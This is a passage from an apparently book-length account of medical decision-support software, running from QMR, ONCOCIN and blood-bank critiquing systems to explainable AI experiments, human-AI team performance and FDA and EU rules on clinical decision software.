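Randolph Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, came to think that a complete consultation was usually more than a doctor needed. In his history, he writes that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they meet a difficult case, and that they are more likely to be stuck on one point. In the 1980s he and Myers moved the same disease profiles to a personal computer and built a new program around them called Quick Medical Reference (QMR).

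QMR could still produce a diagnosis from a full set of findings, but it also answered smaller questions within seconds or a few minutes. A doctor could ask which findings are most common in a disease such as gout, which ones would best confirm a suspicion of it, or which other diseases resemble it. QMR could also search for diseases, or groups of related diseases, that fitted a few findings. Given a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a shortage of red blood cells, it listed 135 possibilities, the first of which was subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining.

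QMR could also assess a diagnosis that the doctor proposed. It compared the patient's findings with the profile of that disease and produced three ranked lists:

- findings that the patient had and the diagnosis explained;
- findings that the diagnosis would lead a doctor to expect but the patient did not have;
- findings that the doctor had not mentioned and that would be worth checking next.

For the patient with suspected alcoholic hepatitis, the first list would include alcoholism, tenderness and jaundice, the second would include fever, and the third could include Mallory bodies. The doctor learns what counts against the diagnosis and which test might settle it, without entering 65 findings or waiting for the program to reach its own conclusion. If the patient took a fever-reducing drug an hour ago, the doctor can discount the missing fever and keep the rest of the assessment, which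 a surgeon who reads only "hepatitis, 60 percent" can't do.

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), project members Miller and Masarie argued against their original design. They wrote that early developers had adopted an overambitious model of how a program should help with diagnosis, and that this was one reason so few doctors had accepted such systems. The model resembled a Greek oracle, which received a question and returned a pronouncement. The doctor supplied the facts the program asked for, but the program controlled the rest of the conversation and reached the conclusion.

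Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, picks out two faults they found in this arrangement. It made poor use of physicians' special skill in observing patients, and it did not let them choose how to apply the program's knowledge to the case. He agrees with these criticisms, although his own program, MYCIN, also controlled the consultation and made the doctor wait for its questions.

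Both faults are real, but how much they contributed to doctors' lack of interest is less certain. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run INTERNIST-1 directly, and they needed support from a government grant to get one. QMR was faster, ran on an ordinary office computer and let the doctor take charge, so comparing how many doctors used each program can't show which change mattered. Direct questions help most when the doctor already has a reasonable suspicion. A doctor who hasn't thought of the right disease can't ask QMR to assess it, and has to rely on the ranked lists or the full consultation.

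### ONCOCIN and small changes of dose

QMR's assessment of a proposed diagnosis is an example of *critiquing*, in which the user makes a decision first and the program comments on it. According to *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (2009), such a program may draw attention to risks, suggest improvements or compare alternatives, but its purpose is to support the user's own decision. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, distinguishes critiquing systems from expert systems by their input. An expert system needs only a description of the problem, while a critiquing system also needs the user's solution.

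The Stanford group behind MYCIN moved towards critiquing after putting ONCOCIN into limited use in a clinic. The program advised doctors on drug treatment for cancer patients in clinical trials. Each trial had a protocol of 40 to 60 pages that set out the treatments and the data to collect. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues (1981) point out that a large cancer centre may use 30 to 60 protocols at once and that no doctor is likely to remember the details of even one. Busy doctors often relied on memory anyway, so some patients received too much or too little of a drug.

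Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using ONCOCIN in May 1981. After examining a patient, the doctor filled in a screen that looked like the clinic's paper form, which took five to seven minutes and replaced the paperwork. The program worked out a treatment plan in the meantime. The doctor could approve the plan or change it, and the program recorded any changes.

At first the program required doctors to give a reason for even tiny changes to its recommended dose. When a patient restarted treatment after an interrupted cycle and the blood counts didn't require a reduction, one rule set the dose at 75 percent of the previous one. For a patient who had been taking 100 milligrams, the program would recommend 75. If the drug came in 40-milligram tablets, the doctor might sensibly prescribe two, and then have to justify the extra 5 milligrams.

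*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes how the team dealt with such complaints. Its cancer specialists set a range for each drug within which dose changes were insignificant, and the program stopped requiring reasons for changes inside that range. If the range in the example ran from 70 to 80 milligrams, the doctor could prescribe 80 without giving a reason. The team also had the program repeat the dose from the patient's last visit whenever it was within the acceptable range, so that the same trivial disagreement didn't recur every few weeks.

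The ranges made the program less annoying and its questions more informative. If a question appears after every change, doctors learn to type anything that will dismiss it. With the ranges, a question appears only when a change falls outside them, so the doctor knows the difference may matter. But the protocols did not contain these ranges, so the team had to add them. A protocol gives the correct dose, but only an experienced specialist can say how far from it a doctor can safely go.

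### Comparing the doctor's plan with the program's

Even with the ranges, a doctor who had already decided on a treatment had to look at the program's plan and correct it. In 1983 Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe described a version of ONCOCIN that reversed the order. It worked roughly like this:

1. The doctor enters the patient's data and a treatment plan, without first seeing a recommendation.
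2. The program uses the same data to work out its own plan.
3. It compares the two plans from the most general decision downwards, starting with questions such as whether to treat the patient now and moving on to the drugs and their doses.
4. It ignores differences too small to matter medically.
5. If an important difference remains, it explains why it would have decided otherwise, using the rules that led to its own choice.

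Langlotz and Shortliffe used hierarchical plan analysis, which compares the doctor's plan with the program's, starting with the broadest decision. Suppose a doctor prescribes four drugs at full dose, but the program would postpone treatment because the patient's white blood cell count is too low. A line-by-line comparison would report four wrong doses. Hierarchical plan analysis finds one disagreement, about whether to treat the patient today, and gives the blood count as the reason. The doctor can then challenge that reason, for example if a newer test shows that the count has recovered.

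The doctor in this session has less to read than someone using MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands, and doesn't have to decide when to ask for an explanation. The program explains only the points where the doctor's plan differs from its own. If the plans agree, it explains nothing and the doctor can carry on.

ONCOCIN could use its own plan as the standard because the protocol usually specified what to do, but many medical decisions have several acceptable answers. At Yale, Perry Miller built ATTENDING, a program that commented on an anaesthetist's plan for a patient about to have surgery. It discussed the risks and benefits of the proposed approach, along with possible alternatives, and did not treat every departure from a single preferred plan as a mistake. In Tim Miller's much later proposal for "evaluative AI", the program also gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering.

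### A test in blood banks

Before a transfusion, a blood bank must check whether the patient has antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with a set of test cells whose surface markers, called antigens, are known. If the serum doesn't react with a cell that carries a certain antigen, the technologist can usually rule out the antibody against it. The technologist then looks among the remaining antibodies for one, or a combination, that explains all the reactions.

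Antibody identification is well suited to critiquing because it consists of many small steps that a program can observe. The Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA) let technologists mark on a screen, as they would on paper, which antibodies they had ruled out. If someone ruled out an antibody using a cell that didn't justify it, the program could point this out before the mistake affected the rest of the analysis. A program that checks only the final answer can report that it is wrong only after the technologist has based several more steps on the mistake.

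Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who received the program's critiques with technologists who had no decision support. Those who received critiques had a lower rate of misdiagnosis across the four test cases, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 200,000 experiments. In a fuller account in 1999, the group reported that critiquing helped even on a case for which the program's knowledge was inadequate.

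That last finding matters because some of the airline pilots had accepted a poor route from the flight-planning program by default. A technologist using AIDA has already looked at the reactions when a comment appears, so has something to compare it with. The program may also be right about most individual steps even if it can't solve the whole case.

The experiment shows that this form of critiquing is better than no help, but not whether it is better than giving the technologist a finished answer, because neither group received one. To test that, researchers would need a third group who saw the program's diagnosis first, and some cases where that diagnosis was wrong. AIDA's comments may also have helped partly by reminding technologists to follow good procedure, much as the structured forms may have helped the doctors in the later trial of the abdominal pain program.

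### The costs of critiquing

Critiquing saves little work because the user has to form a plan before the program can comment on it. A surgeon spends as long making a diagnosis for the program to critique as making one to check the program's own, but the comments show which part of the diagnosis to look at again. Critiquing adds the least work where people would make the plan anyway, as in the cancer clinic and the blood bank.

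The user also still has to judge the comments. Imagine 100 yes/no decisions in which the doctor alone is right 80 times and the program 85 times, with unrelated errors:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 68 | 12 |
| Doctor wrong | 17 | 3 |

The program objects to 29 of the doctor's 100 decisions, correctly in 17 cases and wrongly in 12. Giving way every time would raise the doctor's correct decisions from 80 to 85. To do better than the program, the doctor has to be right in more than half of the disagreements in which they keep their own answer, as with ordinary advice. Critiquing helps because the doctor has to review only 29 decisions instead of 100 and gets a reason for each objection. However, a doctor who has just committed to a plan may be inclined to defend it.

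In the three cases where both are wrong, the program makes no comment, and the doctor may take its silence for approval. Silence is even harder to interpret when the program's knowledge is incomplete. Irandoust considers the ability to work with limited knowledge an advantage of critiquing systems, and in one respect it is. A program with a list of ten dangerous drug combinations can't recommend a treatment, but it can warn a doctor who prescribes one of the ten. If the doctor prescribes a dangerous combination that isn't on the list, the screen looks the same as it does for a safe prescription. Students in the simulated cockpit missed many more events when they had a computer that usually announced them, and a doctor used to warnings could make the same mistake.

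A system needs more knowledge to comment well on a user's decision than to make a recommendation. ONCOCIN needed a rule for the dose to recommend 75 milligrams, but it also needed the acceptable range to comment sensibly on a prescription for 80. To comment on a plan, it needed a way to identify which disagreements caused others. QMR's designers avoided adding more knowledge by reusing the numbers they already had, so those numbers limited QMR's comments. QMR could report that a finding fitted a diagnosis, but its profiles still didn't separate the causes of a disease from its effects.

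Harry Pople, the computer scientist on the INTERNIST-1 project, tried to build a successor that would represent causes, timing and severity. Myers became frustrated with the work it required. According to Miller, he said he had already put ten years of his own work into the existing profiles and did not have another century left in him for the new ones.

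## The same choice with machine learning, in experiments and in law

Machine learning removes the work that wore Myers out, which was compiling a profile of each disease by hand. The builders instead collect past cases and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's numbers until its answers fit those cases. The result is a *learned model*. Nobody chose its numbers one by one, so there may be nobody who can explain any of them.

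### What is new about a learned model

Not much has changed for the user. *The wizard behind the curtain*, an article from 2016, describes expert systems as opaque because users generally can't see how the software reaches a decision. A surgeon who reads only "appendicitis, 90 percent" can't see how the software reached that figure, whether it used Bayes' theorem or the newest model.

Builders of large neural networks can show users less of the reasoning behind an answer than builders of earlier systems could. The Leeds program stored a likelihood ratio for every finding, MYCIN stored its rules, and a planning program stored its dual prices, so displaying them took little more than a longer printout. A large neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, with millions of adjustable numbers or more. Usually none of those numbers means "tenderness makes appendicitis three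 times as likely", so a surgeon would learn nothing from a printout of them all.

The important distinction is whether each number in a model stands for something a doctor could dispute, not whether the model learned from data. De Dombal's group used a simple form of learning when it counted the Leeds probabilities from patients' records. Some learned models today are just as readable, such as a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

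Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures*, divide medical software by where its knowledge comes from. Some programs apply established knowledge, such as a drug label's warning against combining two drugs. Others infer new knowledge, for instance by searching an intensive care unit's records for factors that predict which patients will do well there. A doctor who doubts the drug warning can read the label, but there is no equivalent text for checking the prediction.

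The prediction may still be right. Evans and Ossorio cite a study in which an algorithm that used data from more than three million operations predicted cardiac risk better than an established index. A doctor who overrides such a program because it contradicts the textbook may be relying on the weaker source. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline also came without its reason, but Clancey could find out that the drug blackens teeth. If a prediction relies on a pattern that medicine can't yet explain, the doctor has no known reason to look up.

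Developers can add an explanation after the model has produced its answer. SHAP, a widely used method, divides credit for the answer among the inputs. An invented example shows how this can mislead. A model gives a 90 percent probability of appendicitis to patients who have both a tender abdomen and a high white cell count, and 10 percent to everyone else. If half the patients have each finding, independently of the other, the average answer is 30 percent. For a patient with both findings, SHAP starts from that average and credits each finding with 30 points to reach 90.

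The surgeon then learns that the laboratory mixed up two samples and that this patient's white cell count is normal. If the surgeon subtracts the 30 points SHAP assigned to the count, the estimate falls to 60 percent. If the surgeon also counts the normal result as 30 points against appendicitis, it falls to 30 percent. The model's actual output for this patient is 10 percent. SHAP's shares are correct by its definition, but they suggest that the model adds up separate findings, when it responds only to the combination. The Leeds program's likelihood ratios would have given the surgeon the exact figure. MYCIN's rule trace also avoided this error, because it showed the rules the program had actually used.

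### Miller's case against recommendations

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes the history of decision support as a series of mistaken assumptions about users. Designers first assumed that people would consider a recommendation without reasons and follow it when they should, but people ignored good recommendations or followed bad ones. Miller points out that without reasons, users can judge a recommendation only by the program's overall accuracy and their own knowledge. The overall accuracy is the same for every case, so experts rely on their own knowledge and novices rely on the program.

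Designers then added explanations, assuming that people would pay attention to them. In several experiments that Miller cites, most participants didn't. Some who did became overconfident, even when the explanation contained no useful information. Miller's group watched expert board-game players use an AI assistant and found that adding explanations did not produce a statistically significant improvement in their play.

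Miller also objects that these explanations give only the case for the recommended answer and against its rivals. A surgeon who suspects the gallbladder learns why the program ranks appendicitis higher, but not what evidence points to the gallbladder. Making the model simple enough to read doesn't solve this, since the surgeon would still have to work out the alternatives by hand.

*Cognitive forcing* withholds the answer so that people have to think, for example until they have made their own decision or 30 seconds have passed. According to Miller, it slightly reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice but did not significantly improve their performance, and participants liked it less than the other designs. Once the answer appears, the user still has to accept or reject it.

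Miller's own proposal, *evaluative AI*, gives evidence for and against whichever option the user wants to examine. It may first narrow the options to a plausible few, but it need not recommend one. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories, and the program highlights three. The doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding count in favour. Its asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against. The doctor can then ask the same about melanoma.

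QMR offered much of this in the 1980s by listing what a proposed diagnosis did and did not explain, so the "paradigm shift" Miller argues for is partly a return to an older design. He gives it a firmer basis in research on how people decide. One study he cites followed trainee anaesthetists through a difficult case. Those who fixed on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A program that supplies such evidence on request would suit people who work this way.

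At a talk, Miller asked more than 100 people to choose between a friend who announces the right answer and one who comments on their ideas. Only three chose the friend who gives the answer. This is weak evidence of what people want at work, because participants in the experiments disliked being made to think.

He limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone is accountable and has time to explore. Plain recommendations may be better for decisions made in bulk. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well, and that the design is unlikely to reduce mental effort. The design doesn't help with values either, so the surgeon with the frail patient would still have to judge how bad an unnecessary operation would be.

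### Two tests of evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled comparison in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 people recruited online whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, given six features such as its age and location. The model was a naive Bayes classifier, which does the same kind of calculation as the Leeds program. For each feature, participants could see the *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, a bar for each feature can show how much it adds to the total. The Leeds printout did not show this.

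One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about that price. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and the third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who is 80 percent sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong.

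| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Its evidence only | 59% | 54% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 76% | 53% | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence on all three prices had the best scores and took no longer. They were also best at telling the model's wrong answers from its right ones, and were 1.9 times as likely to reject an answer when it was wrong as when it was right, compared with 1.5 times for those who saw the recommendation.

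But rejecting more advice helps a lot when half of it is wrong. Suppose people agreed at the same rates with a model that was right about 90 houses in 100. Those who saw the recommendation would accept 74 correct answers, and those who saw evidence on all three prices would accept 68. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one, the totals would be about 77 and 73 right answers. Under these assumptions, showing the evidence without the recommendation produces more right answers only if the model is right less than about 76 percent of the time. People might behave differently with a better model.

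Evidence can also mislead as thoroughly as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. The true price was high, but all the participants chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) came closer to Miller's design by letting people decide whether to look at the evidence. The 375 participants in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The model, a logistic regression, classified 15 of the 20 people in the pool correctly, and SHAP sorted the characteristics into evidence for and against an above-median income.

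| Help available | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI had the worst Brier score, but the differences could be due to chance. Each person made only four estimates, so the scores are noisy and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Participants also had little to gain from the model, since 44 percent of the people who worked alone beat its score of 0.178.

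The record of button clicks is more informative and shows that only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round, as Miller had feared. People who had any kind of help also mentioned fewer of the 20 characteristics when describing how they had decided. The average was 3.1 for those without help and 1.6 for the evaluative group. Short written answers are a crude record of thinking, but these give no sign that the evaluative design kept people more involved than a plain recommendation did.

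Both experiments used lay people on small tasks, while Miller had accountable experts in mind. The earlier test of critiquing in blood banks is closer to what he describes. It used trained technologists, who made fewer mistakes when they had a program's comments.

### What people and models achieve together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Whether the system explained its answers made no significant difference.

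Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. The people who were good at identifying birds could tell when to overrule the model, but those reading hotel reviews could not, so they fell short of the break-even condition.

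These figures are out of date because the models of late 2026 are far stronger than those in the experiments. More decisions now resemble the hotel reviews, where the person performs worse than the model. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined in 2026 fit this pattern, since clinicians did not improve on a more accurate program in any of them. Kornowicz cites a study in which the AI outperformed people working alone by up to 15.5 percentage points, yet people who had its help did not clearly improve.

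### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Explanations so rarely helped, in their view, because most describe how the model behaved instead. Suppose a program reads a patient's 300-page record and reports an allergy to penicillin. With a chart of the words that most influenced the model, the doctor must still trust the answer or read the record, but a link to the nurse's note about a rash after penicillin lets the doctor check the answer in ten seconds.

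It doesn't matter here whether the note is what led the model to its answer. A highlighted path through a maze proves that there is a way out, however the program found it. So if explanations misdescribe learned models, the problem is serious when a user has to judge the model's reasoning, but much less serious when the user can judge the answer. Conversely, MYCIN's trace accurately described its reasoning but couldn't show a doctor that the patient had *E. coli*.

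Some explanations seem to help without meeting Fok and Weld's strict condition. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, gave 105 novices a restaurant planning task and a program that recommended the next step, sometimes a poor one. Some participants saw only the step. Others also saw either how it would make later steps possible or which part of the job it belonged to. In car assembly, for example, naming the part of the job would change "fasten the bolts" to "fasten the bolts for the chassis".

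Participants who knew the purpose of each step avoided more of the poor recommendations than either of the other groups. They also did better after the researchers switched the program off, which suggests that they had learned to do the task themselves. Users who know a step's purpose can check it against the state of the job, although the purpose doesn't prove that the step is right. If a step is meant to complete the chassis and the chassis is already finished, the step is wrong. The program could display these purposes because it planned in subgoals from the start. A learned model that goes directly from situation to recommendation may have no such purposes to display.

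### The rising cost of redoing the work

Redoing a diagnosis takes the surgeon about 20 minutes. The work that people now hand to AI models can take a person far longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in a skilled person's time, for a model to complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put that length at up to 27 hours for public models, on new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. It doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

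Someone who gives a model a 27-hour task and has no way to check the result except to redo it will spend 27 hours on it, more than three working days, and so saves nothing. Someone who accepts the result unchecked will be wrong half the time. With a cheaper check, the sum changes. If it takes *c* hours and the person does the work only when the check fails, the expected time is

c + 0.5 × 27 = c + 13.5 hours.

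Using the model therefore saves time if a reliable check takes less than 13.5 hours. A two-hour check brings the total down to 15.5 hours. As tasks get longer, accepting the answer and redoing the work both become worse options, and whether the model is useful depends almost entirely on the checking time, *c*.

METR's tasks are largely software, where running a program against a set of tests can expose many errors in minutes. Mathematics has an even better check: if a model writes its proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, a computer can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. A reader can then accept a proof of thousands of lines without following any of them. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, much as the workshop's manager has to check that a batch of desks earns £5,000, but the statement is usually far shorter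 than the proof.

A recommendation to operate has no such check. The surgeon finds out during the operation whether it was right. If the system wrongly advised waiting, the surgeon may find out when the appendix bursts.

### Competent human intervention

US law has relied on the doctor's judgment as a safeguard since the days of expert systems. In 1987 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a draft policy on software. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the draft exempted makers of some products from notifying the agency before sale. These products included teaching software, general-purpose software, and products that gave an opportunity for "competent human intervention". Makers of products that excluded such intervention had to notify the agency. A 1989 draft repeated the policy.

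On a plain reading, the Leeds program would have been exempt, because a surgeon read its printout and decided how to treat the patient. The FDA did not ask whether the surgeon could tell good advice from bad, though Bainbridge had argued four years earlier that people can't properly check a computer that decides better than they do.

Congress added a condition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act takes some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the FDA's hands, if it meets four criteria:

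1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can require it to be safe and effective before doctors get it. If the software meets all four criteria, the doctor's review replaces the FDA's.

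The FDA's first reading of the fourth criterion would have fit Woods's account of the problem. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) reports that the test in a draft guidance was whether the user could reach the same recommendation alone, which would mean a doctor could redo the decision. Software that finds patterns no doctor knows about would fail this test almost by definition, however accurate it was.

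Evans and Ossorio noticed a gap in the Act. The manufacturer only has to intend the software to explain its advice to doctors, even if it fails to do so. In practice, they write, the manufacturer's own statements tend to determine what the FDA takes that intention to be. A company can therefore state the right purpose on the label even if no doctor has ever used the explanation to catch a mistake.

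### The guidance now in force

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency currently applies the four criteria. It isn't binding, but developers plan around it. It no longer depends on doctors reaching the same answer alone. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell doctors:

- what the software is for, and for which patients;
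- what information it uses;
- how the developers built and tested it, on what data and with what results;
- what is particular to this patient, including any missing data.

Most of this describes the software in general and helps a doctor decide how far to trust it. Only the last item concerns the case at hand. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient.

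Learned models can qualify, since the FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable methods. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its label states its purpose and its users, and the doctor has plenty of time. The FDA would still treat it as a device because the doctor can't tell which information from the record it considers, whether the developers tested it on separate and varied data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A list of influential variables from a method like SHAP might well satisfy the FDA on the last point, even if the list were misleading, as it would be for the surgeon in the appendicitis example.

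The FDA has become more lenient toward software that gives a single answer. It still holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific output or directive instead of options. But it now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA has not defined that phrase. One of the permitted examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, much as MYCIN did in the 1970s.

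This exception is somewhat circular. The doctor is supposed to judge whether the program's answer is right, but the program may present a single answer only if the alternatives are not appropriate. Only the developer is in a position to settle that before the doctor sees the screen. If the program wrongly rules out a gallbladder problem, the surgeon sees only "appendicitis", presented in the same way as the clear cases for which the FDA allows a single answer.

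The agency is stricter about urgent decisions. It doesn't consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. Covington notes that the 2026 revision moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth. It fits better there, because the problem is the doctor's limited time and not the form of the advice.

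The FDA would probably regulate the Leeds program as a device today. The program would do well on the first three criteria, since it worked from symptoms and gave several possibilities. But an inflamed appendix can burst overnight, so the FDA would look at the program's accuracy, for which de Dombal's group had strong evidence, instead of relying on a tired surgeon to find its mistakes.

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the FDA plans to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI over the coming year.

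### A right to review and an ability to review

European law starts from a similar idea but exempts less. Thorogood and colleagues describe a 2017 ruling on prescribing software, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among the functions that can be exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies a problem in both Europe and the United States. The law uses the manufacturer's intended purpose to separate software that informs a decision from software that drives it, but a system's real influence depends on how people behave when they use it.

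The FDA discusses that behaviour, called automation bias, in its guidance and says that time pressure makes it worse. Yet its remedy for decisions that aren't urgent is mostly to provide more information.

In one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, a program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. The doctor gets the full reports, a summary of each study's strength and the studies that best match the patient. The FDA expects the doctor to have "sufficient time and training" to assess them. Reading ten studies properly, at 20 minutes each, would take more than three hours. A cancer specialist might do this once and use what they learn for many patients, but a doctor who sees two such cases a year is more likely to look only at the top of the list.

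Even a doctor who reads everything may not be able to improve on the ranking. Skitka's students had accurate gauges to review and still followed most of the wrong prompts. To improve on the ranking, a doctor must tell right recommendations from wrong ones well enough to meet the break-even condition, and none of the four criteria measures this. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to run usability tests to check whether their software meets the fourth criterion, but it doesn't say what those tests should measure. A useful test would mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how many of each the doctors accept.
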